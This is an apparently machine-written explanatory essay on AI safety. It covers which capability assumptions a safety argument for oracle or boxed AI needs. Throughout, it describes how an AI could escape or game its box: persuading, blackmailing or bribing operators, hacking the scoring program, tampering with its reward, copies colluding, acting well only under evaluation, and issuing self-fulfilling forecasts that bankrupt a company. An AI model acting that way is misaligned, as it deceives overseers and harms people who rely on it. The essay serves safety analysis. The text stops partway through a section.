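# Which capabilities to assume when judging whether an oracle or boxed AI is safe

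## Oracles, boxes and why assumed capabilities matter

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI meant to affect the world only by answering questions. An engineer might ask an oracle how likely a bridge is to carry a certain load, then decide for herself whether to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The entry concerns superintelligent oracles, which would far exceed human intellectual ability. The hope is that people could use such a system's knowledge without letting it act.

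A box is the set of physical, software and human barriers meant to restrict an AI to the permitted channel. For example, a boxed AI might run on a computer in a locked room, with no network connection, and exchange text with one operator. Oracles and boxes usually appear together, but either can exist alone. A question-answering program on an ordinary internet server is an oracle without a box, and a game-playing agent sealed inside a simulation is boxed but is not an oracle.

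*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confining such systems, contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on goals of its own. Genies and sovereigns act in the world directly, so mistakes in their goals affect it directly too. The appeal of an oracle is that a person decides whether to act on its answers. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made the case for a related idea, "Scientist AI", an honest predictor that is not itself an agent. Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice.

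Anyone who claims that such a design is safe has to say which harms it prevents. A failure mode is a specific way in which the design leads to harm: an operator reads a persuasive answer, for example, and connects the machine to the internet. Many proposals also divide the oracle's work into episodes. An episode is one question, its answer and its reward, after which the designers intend the system's stake in the outcome to end. If an oracle forecasts Tuesday's rainfall and a program scores the forecast against a rain gauge on Tuesday night, nothing that happens on Wednesday should matter to the system. (The reward is a number that the training process uses to reinforce whatever behaviour earned it.)

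One failure mode that doesn't require the AI to escape is the self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because people read it and react. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

### Capability, goal and channel

Whether any of these failures can happen depends on what the system can do, what it is trying to do, and what its channels allow. Discussions of oracles often conflate the three. An informal argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which LessWrong summarises, helps distinguish them.

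Yudkowsky argues that very few of the many things an oracle could believe are correct, and that whatever picks them out is an optimisation process whose goal is to have correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might conclude that it could answer a question better by turning all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

The conclusion needs three premises, about the system's goal, its capability and its access to the world. The first is that the system pursues correct beliefs by any available means, acting on the world where that helps, rather than only computing an answer from the data it has. The second is that it knows how to bring about the conversion of matter, which is a very large capability to assume. The third is that it has some path from a text terminal to the matter outside, such as a reader who follows its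 instructions. If any of the three is false, the system can't cause disaster in this particular way. A safety argument can work by removing any one of them, but it has to say which, because the reasons for believing that a system lacks a goal are quite different from the reasons for believing that it lacks a skill.

The vocabulary of the field does not help here. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* groups methods of control under headings that include "capability control" and "motivational control". Capability control covers physically securing the oracle and restricting the information that it can receive or send. In the terms used here, most of that restricts channels. A superintelligent system in a concrete bunker is no less intelligent for the concrete, and what the bunker changes is how much of the intelligence can reach anyone. (What such barriers can be expected to withstand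 is a subject of its own.)

Goals and capabilities vary separately too. In a note, *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual view that high intelligence does not guarantee safe motives. However, nobody can judge whether a channel is narrow enough without some view of the capabilities of the system using it. A line of text from a weather model is harmless to the person reading it, but a line of the same length may not be if the system writing it can work out what would persuade that particular operator at that moment.

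A long-standing disagreement about whether oracles are worth building depends partly on this point. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* contains an argument that a safe oracle is strictly easier to make than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts for itself, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is far shorter than any full account of human values. Luke Muehlhauser published a taxonomy of oracles, drawing on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, that makes the opposite case. According to LessWrong's account, an oracle that has goals can be safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones, and builders who could manage that might as well build a friendly AI directly.

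The argument for oracles compares the length of two specifications. The argument against them depends on the premise that the system is capable of deeply affecting the world even if it can only answer questions. That premise is plausible for a superintelligence but not for a program that has learned to forecast river levels, so the demand for a complete account of human values doesn't apply to such a program.

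### How the question arose

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had superintelligence in mind. They saw no strong reason to think human intelligence is an upper limit for machines, and thought a system more intelligent than humans would have great power to steer the future according to motives that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they examined methods for controlling a narrower case, an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous", and that even this narrow case presented considerable challenges.

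*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* works from the rule that one should always assume a useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers. It bases this rule on general advantages of software. A machine can run faster than a brain, hold more data, and copy a skill once it has learned it, so trained copies could form a committee that no human group could out-think. The paper takes no position on how likely superintelligence is, saying only that nobody has shown it to be impossible. It also leaves aside how anyone would build the system, since no one could say which approach would succeed.

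That rule determines which precautions are worth having. For example, a honeypot is a tempting resource placed where the oracle is forbidden to go, to test whether it breaks the rules. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates honeypots as important during an oracle's early development but nearly useless once it is superintelligent, because it would recognise the trap. If an oracle leaves the honeypot alone, that is some evidence that it follows the rules if it is weak, but almost none if it is strong.

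By 2019 the discussion had moved to designs that looked much more like machine learning systems, and it was no longer obvious which kind of system people were arguing about. Armstrong had proposed the counterfactual oracle, originally a reward maximiser that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) reported that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had asked whether a simple sequence predictor could take the reward maximiser's place. Armstrong concluded that it could, so the same safety idea applied to both kinds of system.

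Readers noticed the gap in an online discussion of the counterfactual oracle that year. One asked how an automated scoring system could be secure against a superintelligence, and why anyone assumed that people could shut the oracle down in time, given that it needs at least a little time to think. The same reader was unsure what capabilities the proposal assumed, and wondered whether the system was just a more powerful version of the machine learning of the day. Another participant was also unsure, and replied that part of the remaining work was to find out which capabilities would allow the design to be both safe and useful.

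The words "safe and useful" make that reply more demanding than it looks, because a system usually has to be weak enough to be safe but must also be capable enough to be useful. A design that is safe only for systems too weak to answer the questions people care about is of little use.

A related dispute that September shows what happens when the assumption is left unstated. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) recast the design as supervised learning, in which a program adjusts a model until its outputs match known answers. Dai argued that if the oracle's output goes only to a simple program during training, which measures its distance from the right answer, the oracle can neither tamper with its score nor make its own predictions come true. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scoring program is a physical system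 in the same world as the oracle, and that making it hard to hack leads back to the problems of boxing, with "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you" still running inside.

Christiano replied that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, would not optimise for hacking the scorer. He saw the worry as a matter of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model pursues the objective that its training was meant to instil. Dai then pointed out that one model might minimise the true distance between its output and the answer, while another minimises whatever number the scoring program reports, and that the two behave identically in every training episode where no hacking occurs. Dai later added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind about the original claim.

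Turner reasoned about a capable system already searching for a way around its constraints, while Christiano reasoned about what a particular training method tends to produce, so both can be right. But the answer to whether the counterfactual oracle is safe depends on which of these systems the reader assumes.

### One question, two systems

A comment under Dai's post describes an oracle that everyone can consult and believes. It forecasts that a company's share price will collapse by the end of the day, and the price collapses because everyone believes the forecast. With a few invented numbers, this case shows how much the assumed capability matters.

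Suppose the shares trade at 100. On Monday an investor asks the oracle for Friday's closing price, and the oracle publishes a single number, *p*. On Friday a program scores the answer by its error, |*p* − *c*(*p*)|, where *c*(*p*) is the closing price after investors have seen the forecast *p*. An honest estimate is 98, with an expected error of about 3 because markets are noisy. Suppose also that a forecast of zero from such a trusted source would frighten off lenders and customers and bankrupt the company by Friday. Then *c*(0) = 0, and a forecast of zero has no error.

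Now suppose the oracle is a curve-fitting program. It finds a pattern in past prices, extends it to Friday and prints 98. It has no representation of lenders or customers, so it never compares the consequences of different forecasts. It can fail in the same ways as other statistical forecasting programs, because the pattern may break, the data may be stale or too many people may rely on the same number. An analyst can learn a lot by testing the program on old prices that its developers held back from training. She should still ask whether the developers keep refitting it to prices that its own forecasts have moved, since self-fulfilling patterns can enter the data that way even if the program does no planning.

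A planner that understands its readers and chooses whichever answer will score best would act differently from the curve-fitting program. It works out how the market would respond to each possible forecast. It expects an error of about 3 if it forecasts 98 and no error if it forecasts zero, so it prints zero. The company fails and the forecast gets a perfect score. The planner broke no rule and stayed in its box, and it used the same channel as the curve-fitting program, one number a week.

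The test on old prices would not have revealed this. Old prices cannot react to a new forecast, so the planner also does best on that test by estimating honestly, and its record may match or beat the curve-fitter's. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that several different policies can achieve minimal error on an oracle's historical training data and then behave differently elsewhere. One property that matters there is consequence-blindness, which means that the system chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's effects.

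Consequence-blindness is a property of how a system chooses, so a system can know a great deal and still be consequence-blind. An oracle might model every lender in the market, use that knowledge only to make its estimate more accurate, and still print 98. The planner's understanding of its readers therefore does not by itself ruin the company. But it does make the ruinous answer available, so anyone arguing that the system is safe has to explain why it will not choose that answer. The curve-fitting program needs no such explanation, provided the analyst is right about what it can do.

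Analysts use three main assumptions about a system's capabilities. The unlimited-capability assumption is that the system can find and carry out any option its channels allow. The learned-model assumption is that the system is what current training methods would produce with more computing power and better optimisation. The measured-capability assumption is that the system can do what tests show, plus a stated margin.

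## What a capability assumption has to state

Each of these three assumptions fills the same gap in a safety claim. Written out in full, the claim has this form:

For every capability profile *c* in a set *C* and every goal *g* in a set *G*, a system with that profile and goal does not cause harm *H* when people run it under design *D*.

A capability profile describes what a system can do, ability by ability. In the share-price example, *H* is the company's bankruptcy and *D* is the weekly publication of one number. If *C* contains only the curve-fitting program, the claim holds. If *C* also contains the planner, and *G* contains the goal of minimising error, the claim is false, because one counterexample disproves a claim about every member of a set.

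Enlarging *C* therefore makes the claim stronger and harder to prove. A proof for a large set also covers every smaller set inside it, which is why *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) treats the oracle as arbitrarily superintelligent. Each item added to a list of things the system cannot do weakens the claim, because it removes profiles from *C*. The same reasoning applies to the security of protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) studies security goals of the form "for all *x*, hypothesis implies conclusion", where a hypothesis might be that nobody has stolen a certain key. Adding a hypothesis can never make such a goal fail, because it only rules out some possible courses of events.

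A small *C* makes safety easier to prove, but the proof applies to an actual machine only if someone shows that the machine's profile lies in *C* and its goal in *G*. For example, a safety proof may take only a page if it assumes that the system cannot plan, but someone then has to show that the system, after months of training, cannot plan. Assuming nothing about the system removes this step, but there may then be no proof that the design is safe.

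Leaving *C* unstated also makes a safety claim hard to test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make this point in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which concerns defences against adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. They ask that every proposed defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, either no experiment could refute the defence or almost any experiment could, since an attacker with no limits can flip bits in the network's stored parameters. They also expect critics to stay within the threat model. If a defence is meant to withstand small changes to an image, a large change that fools it is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. By the same rule, a story about a superintelligence that talks its way out of a box doesn't refute a claim about a river-forecasting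 program, though it does show how little that claim covers.

### Capability as a list of abilities

It is tempting to define *C* as everything below some level of intelligence, but abilities do not rise together. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. She cannot imagine everything that the program might do on the board, but she can be sure that it will not knock the board over. Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay from Christiano's blog, makes the general point that AI is not advancing along any single scale of capability, so anyone who calls a safety technique "scalable" should specify which kind of progress it can handle. (Arbital is a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment.)

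Arbital's *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty* says that anyone who predicts a dangerous behaviour should name the abilities that would produce it. For example, to resist being switched off, a system must know that it is a computer with an off switch and be able to reason backwards from its goals to the actions that serve them, according to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, quoted in *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, similarly separates planning and awareness of how power works from skill at tasks such as research or persuasion.

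An oracle needs knowledge of the world to answer questions, and with that knowledge it can give an answer whose danger the reader cannot see. *Advanced agent properties* compares such a reader to somebody in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Other readers will understand the answer and want to use it to cause harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, describes misuse by naming an actor, a means and a target. In one of its examples, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

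A system that knows its own situation knows, for example, that it is a program, that people read its output, and that the questions it is getting may be a test. The planner in the share-price example had to know that investors would see its prediction in order to choose a self-fulfilling one. With the same kind of knowledge, a system could behave well only while it is being tested. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert report of the same name, notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly.

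A system that can plan across months could undermine the division of work into episodes. It might answer accurately for a year, until its operators stop checking, and then exploit their trust. It has no reason to do this if its goal really ends with each episode, so the claim needs *G* as well as *C*.

An oracle that can persuade people can escape through its operator. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* mentions social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery, as well as answers with subtle effects on the world that eventually lead to the oracle's release. Flawless software prevents none of these. An oracle that is skilled at finding software flaws can escape without human help, and this skill can also undo a bound that looked secure. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, but this bound holds only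 while the game is the program's only channel. *Cognitive uncontainability* adds the condition that the program must not be able to turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the opponent.

An oracle that can influence its own reward can get it without answering correctly. *Scalable AI control* describes a user who rewards a learning system by pressing a button. As the system becomes more capable, it is liable to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get more presses. An oracle may use persuasion or hacking to tamper with its reward, but reward tampering should be listed separately because it can happen entirely inside the box if the scoring program also runs there.

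Coordination with other systems matters whenever one AI checks another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is the most direct threat for oracles, because having a second copy review the first copy's answers provides no protection if the copies can agree to pass each other's work. Even a weak oracle can contribute to such a failure. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes the risk that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in a specialised oracle to manipulate its user.

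Many of these failures require several abilities at once, so a safety argument can rest on the absence of any one of them. Suppose an oracle has only two ways out of its box. It can talk the operator into releasing it, which takes persuasion and knowledge of its own situation, or it can break the software, which takes skill at finding flaws and the same knowledge. An author can rule out both routes by showing either that the oracle doesn't know its own situation or that it is poor at both persuasion and finding flaws. Neither assumption is weaker than the other, and the author can use whichever is easier to establish.

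Mittal and Thakkar prove the general rule for protocols, which is that a set of assumptions is enough exactly when it contains, for every minimal attack, at least one assumption that would stop that attack. In one of their protocols, a message is encrypted twice with different keys and stays secure as long as at least one key is secret. Their method needs a finite list of candidate assumptions and software that finds the attacks. Nobody has a complete list of attacks for a capable oracle, so the rule can help organise an argument about an oracle's safety but cannot certify that argument.

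### Two profiles, neither stronger

One profile is stronger than another if it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. Many pairs of profiles cannot be ranked this way. Imagine two systems scored from 0 to 10 on each ability. The "talker" scores 8 for persuasion and 2 for finding software flaws, and the "hacker" has the reverse scores. They are equal in everything else, and both average 5 on these two abilities. Suppose that free conversation with the operator is unsafe if the system scores 6 or more for persuasion, that a connection to the office network is unsafe if it scores 6 or more for finding software flaws, and that a system that can print only one number cannot persuade anyone.

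| Design | Talker (8, 2) | Hacker (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation, no network | Fails: the operator releases it | Holds |
| One number per answer, office network | Holds | Fails: it breaks into the network |
| One number per answer, no network | Holds | Holds |

Testing the conversational design on the hacker would reveal no problems, but it would provide no evidence about the talker. Both systems fit the assumption of "average ability of at most 5", so that assumption cannot support either of the first two designs. The last design can handle both systems, but it can only answer questions whose answer is a single number.

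A reader commenting under *Advanced agent properties* similarly complained that the article switches between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader recommended control methods that work across a wide range of capabilities.

### The window between two bounds

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, so it needs an upper bound on the system's abilities in the areas that the harm requires. To be useful, the system must also be able to answer the questions it is given, which sets a lower bound on the abilities needed for those answers. The design works only for capability profiles that satisfy both bounds.

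The window can be wide if the bounds fall on different abilities. A river-forecasting oracle might need a score of 6 for knowledge of rivers, while the harm its designers fear begins at a persuasion score of 5. A system that scores 7 for rivers and 1 for persuasion fits in the window. But if a diplomat asks the oracle what wording would bring a reluctant minister to sign a treaty, a good answer might take a persuasion score of 6. If the harm still begins at 5, the window is empty, and on this argument no system can be both safe and useful for this question.

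Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, think inability arguments can provide strong evidence that fairly limited systems are safe, but expect them to stop working as systems become more useful. Their version of the argument must hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, just as an infant cannot steal a diamond that nobody is guarding. An AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model, they also want a margin of safety between what tests show it can do and what the harm requires, which further limits the systems the argument can cover.

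A box can widen the range of capabilities at which an AI is safe. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument and compare it to keeping a robber in jail. The upper bound is then the capability needed to defeat the barriers, which may be higher than the capability needed to do harm without them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that boxing may be infeasible for a highly intelligent system but still useful for more limited ones.

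Safety sometimes needs a lower bound on capability as well. A victim of bullying might ask a chatbot what tactics a hostile coworker could use against her, but a bully looking for ideas could send the same message. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) models this situation as a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. The oracle has unlimited computing power but cannot tell the victim from the bully, so it gives both the same advice.

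The theorem specifies the players' limits exactly. The attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as every problem in DET, a class that includes solving systems of linear equations, but nothing harder. In almost all games of this kind, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving such a system. An oracle that always tells the defender enough to compute her best strategy therefore always tells the attacker enough to compute his. An oracle that could recognise the defender and advise her privately would avoid the problem, so the harm arises because the system lacks this ability. Mattsson and colleagues chose this all-or-nothing structure because it gives helpfulness and harmfulness precise meanings, and they don't claim that most real conflicts have it.

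### A theorem about capability vectors

Some safety arguments also depend on the order in which abilities appear. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, sets one out formally. Developers might plan to switch off any AI that becomes dangerously capable, but by then it may be able to stop them. Conitzer's unorthodox proposal is to give the AI the primary goal of getting itself shut down, and a secondary goal of being helpful. (*AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a forerunner in which the system's rewards are never positive, so that in theory it prefers to stop existing.)

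The AI runs inside two nested boxes, with an off switch between them. The designers make the outer box as strong as they can, but deliberately keep the inner box weak so that any worrying ability also provides a way out of it. If they fear manipulation, for example, they might let the AI open the inner box by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier than actual manipulation. A system too weak to reach the switch does useful work, such as answering questions, while a stronger one turns itself off.

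Conitzer represents each system by a vector of its capabilities. For every dangerous vector *c*, he assumes that there is a vector *a*, strictly lower in every entry, for which four things are true:

- Any system with the abilities in *a*, or with abilities above them, can break out of the inner box.
- Developers will at some point try a system *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
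- System *b* will immediately break out of the inner box and press the switch.
- The developers will then stop creating stronger systems.

The informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, nobody will create a system with a dangerous vector. Suppose, for contradiction, that developers create *c*. They must have tried *b* earlier, and *b* lies above *a*, so it could leave the inner box. It left at once and pressed the switch, so the developers stopped there and never created *c*.

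Only the condition about breaking out is purely about abilities. The condition on *b*'s behaviour is about its goal, and the other two are about what developers do.

The argument can fail if development skips the intermediate systems, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each system has two scores, the first for persuasion and the second for finding software flaws, and the inner box opens to any system with a software score of at least 4. For the dangerous vector *c* = (7, 8), the designers can take *a* = (3, 4), and a system at *b* = (5, 6) would provide the warning. But one training run takes development from (2, 3) straight to (7, 8). The earlier system could not open the box, so it worked normally and gave no warning, and the developers never tried anything like *b*. The new system can reach the switch and might still press it, but the theorem was supposed to guarantee that nobody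 would create such a system.

The abilities might also arrive in another order. Suppose that development moves in small steps from (2, 2) to (5, 3) and then to (7, 3), and that a persuasion score of 7 is dangerous by itself. The last system, *c*, can manipulate its operators but cannot open the inner box. No suitable *a* exists for this *c*, because *c* would lie above *a* and so would also be able to get out. Moving in small steps does not prevent this. In this design, raising the system's software score to 4 would make it safer, so a bare upper bound on capability would be the wrong assumption.

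Conitzer's remedy is to provide a separate way out for each dangerous ability. The designers must either think of every such ability in advance or be lucky enough that one they planned for arrives before any they overlooked. The condition about the AI's goal is no easier to guarantee. A model trained to complete all its objectives might postpone the shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, and make major changes to the world in the meantime. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the theorem mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof.

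### What a complete assumption lists

Models of attackers in computer security commonly specify the attacker's assumptions, goals and capabilities, as *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025) explains. For an oracle, a complete capability assumption lists six items:

- Abilities. Each relevant ability needs its own bound, upper or lower as the argument requires. A flood-forecasting oracle might need at least a certain accuracy about rivers and at most a certain skill at persuasion.
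- Goals. The author states which goals the argument covers, such as reducing the error of this week's forecast, and whether it still holds if training has produced a different goal.
- Channels. These include every route by which the system can receive information or affect anything, and not only the one that its designers intend people to use.
- Time and computing power. A program that has one minute on one machine may be unable to find a software flaw that it would find in a month on a thousand machines.
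- Number of copies. Clymer and colleagues assess a whole "macrosystem" of models, ordinary software and people, and give OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances as an example. A bound on one copy says little about what many copies can do together. Some attacker models for blockchains likewise limit how many participants an attacker can infect.
- The event that would void the assumption. Retraining the model or giving it new tools is an obvious candidate. Clymer and colleagues would approve a system only for a fixed period, and would withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case. Leaving the system unchanged is not enough, since Conitzer points out that a widely publicised discovery could enable an existing AI to do something that it couldn't do before. Crossing a capability threshold should also void the assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers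 it feasible to set such thresholds for current and near-future models, but difficult to anticipate what precautions capabilities far beyond them will need.

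## Assuming unlimited capability

The simplest approach is to assume no upper bound on any of the system's abilities. Nobody then has to estimate how persuasive it is or how good it is at finding software flaws.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about an oracle's power because they thought nobody could estimate how powerful AI would become, how easily an answer could manipulate a person, or what precautions an oracle's users would take. They reasoned that a solution to the hardest case would also give assurance in easier ones.

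The model is a very small Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that chooses actions and collects rewards. A person asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. The ordinary outputs end the episode. The output *e* eventually leads to the oracle's release, which earns strictly more reward than any other outcome, so any intelligent oracle in this position picks *e*.

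Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that at least one harmful output, *e*, exists and that the oracle finds it, so they don't need to know what *e* contains. A designer can then either remove *e* from the list of possible outputs or change the rewards so that the oracle no longer benefits from choosing it. They propose one design of each kind. The first is an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers, and the second is the counterfactual oracle, which gets no reward when people read its answer.

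### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky proposed a stricter standard, the Omni Test. A design passes if the AI would stay harmless or fail safely even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the AI would cause a disaster, Yudkowsky argues that it in some sense wants to hurt people and is held back only by ignorance and weakness, and he asks why anyone would write such a program.

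He compares this to a fault in a rocket. If NASA engineers found that a certain alignment of four planets would crash the rocket's software and make its engines explode, they would call it a major bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. A correct program does not blow up the rocket under any alignment, and a failure in one strange case suggests that the code handles some more general case wrongly. Likewise, a design that becomes harmful at unlimited power may have a flaw that also matters at lower power, in circumstances nobody has examined.

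Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can be very confident about an advanced system's limits. For example, programmers might plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, but this only works if no gain happens faster than they can react. He would prefer a system that detects its own new abilities and pauses until a programmer approves their use. He also prefers a list of approved kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden plans may not cover options that appear suddenly, while a system that follows only approved plans will not use them.

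He would object even to a safeguard that worked. He considers it a design bug for a system to search for a way around its barriers, however sure the designers are that the search will find nothing. They could have used the computing power that goes into the search for something else.

Designers can still use realistic estimates of ability when planning a second line of defence. They first assume that every barrier will fail, and build a system with no goal of opening unapproved channels to the outside world. They then assume that they have failed, and put the hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The cage can help only if the system's abilities are realistic and limited by physics as people understand it. Yudkowsky accepts this limitation because the cage is a fallback.

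The Omni Test goes further than the unlimited-capability assumption, which leaves the channels in place. Suppose an oracle can only answer yes or no, and neither answer can lead to its release. It cannot escape however capable it is, but it fails the Omni Test because it would escape if it could. By Yudkowsky's standard, a narrow channel belongs to the second line of defence.

The planner in the share-price example also fails. With unlimited power, it could make the closing price match any forecast, and its goal does not favour a forecast at which the company survives. The curve-fitting program passes because no step in its code compares outcomes, so even unlimited power to choose among them would not change what it prints.

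### Options nobody thought of

The main argument against relying on estimated limits is that people cannot list everything a smarter system might do. In a real chess match, for example, a player who only wants to win could distract the opponent, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent had cheated. The organisers could forbid all of these, but if they cannot think of another trick, that is little evidence that a much smarter player could not.

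Almost every practical problem is open-ended in this way, because most things in the world affect many others. In a cautious version of the claim, the probability that a superintelligence has options people cannot foresee is at least one in three, unless its options are as simple as those of an oracle that deals only with what is provable from the standard axioms of set theory. Some oracle researchers try to create such exceptions by restricting the system's options so severely that people can understand all of them.

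However, a system does not necessarily have every option just because nobody can list its options. A pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational effect on the Moon, but probably no intelligence could use the pebble to control anything there. Fox thinks no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute (*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, 2024). A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any calculation an ordinary program can. Within those limits, assuming unlimited capability is a precaution against ignorance, not a prediction of what the system will be able to do.

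### When the hardest case covers the easier ones

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument about the hardest case is only partly right, because "arbitrarily intelligent" can mean two things. If it means that a proof holds for every capability profile, from the weakest to the strongest, then the set *C* contains all of them and the proof covers weak systems too. If it means that the proof holds for a system that always finds the best available action, then *C* contains only that system's profile, and the proof may not apply to any other.

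A safety proof holds for every capability profile if it relies only on what the channels permit. Suppose that a boxed AI can only switch a lamp on or off, that a clerk writes down which, and that neither entry can lead to harm. The AI is then safe however it chooses, so a highly capable AI is as safe in the box as a random number generator. But the proof depends on describing the channel correctly. If the AI can also make the lamp flicker, it might be able to send the clerk a message.

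A safety proof that relies on rewards, however, can hold for the most capable oracle possible and fail for a weaker one. Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle which of two compounds to make next. Naming compound A would earn the oracle a reward of 10, and A is harmless. Naming compound B would earn it 9, but B would poison the staff. A perfect maximiser names A, so the design is safe for that oracle. A weaker oracle might estimate the reward for A at 8 and for B at 11, and so name B.

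How much this matters depends on whether the weaker oracle's errors are random. Suppose there are a million possible compounds and ten are poisonous. An oracle that chose at random would name a poisonous one only once in 100,000 questions on average. But if the features that make a compound look promising also tend to make it toxic, the oracle could make the same mistake repeatedly.

The proof also does not cover a capable system if training has given it a different goal. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large model might carry out the intended function during training and switch to another in use. For example, the oracle might learn to name whichever compound most resembles the chemists' past favourites, because those always earned the highest reward in training. More intelligence would only make the oracle better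 at pursuing the wrong goal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that their designs work from low levels of predictive ability up to possible superintelligence. This is plausible for the design that limits the oracle to a short list of answers if every answer on the list is harmless and the oracle's goal concerns only its current answer, so that it has no reason to spread a dangerous message over several. The other design leaves *e* on the list and removes the reward for choosing it. A more capable oracle is better at finding *e*, but also at recognizing that choosing it earns no reward. Applying this proof to a real system requires showing that the system pursues the reward it was given and is competent enough at doing so.

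### The argument from the halting problem

Some researchers who assume unlimited capability conclude that containment is impossible. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program *R* on an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. They also assume that *R* can imitate any other program. To contain the machine, a control procedure must stop it from acting whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise, so the procedure has to decide whether *R*, given *D*, will do harm.

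Their proof that no procedure can decide this in every case relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program *H* could do this for every program. Someone could then write a program that uses *H* to check its own code, then runs forever if *H* predicts that it will stop and stops if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong about this program either way, so no such *H* can exist.

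Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then performs a fixed action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm does harm if *T* stops, and does no harm if *T* runs forever.
4. A procedure that could always detect harm could therefore determine whether *T* stops, for any *T* and *I*.
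5. No procedure can do that, so no procedure can always detect harm.

A control procedure could still simulate the machine and intervene if the simulation did harm, but the procedure might never finish. In the Max Planck Society's press text *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan says this makes the procedure unusable, because people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. In the abstract of the journal version, published in 2021 under the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues say that "total containment" is impossible in principle.

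Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how hard it can be to judge even a short program. The example program checks the even numbers above 2 in order and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, says that no such number exists, so a proof that the program never opens the safe would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program on every even number up to about two million and the safe stayed shut, but that does not show what will happen at the next number.

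### Proving one program safe

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but points out that engineers only need to judge the particular programs they build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to judge. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

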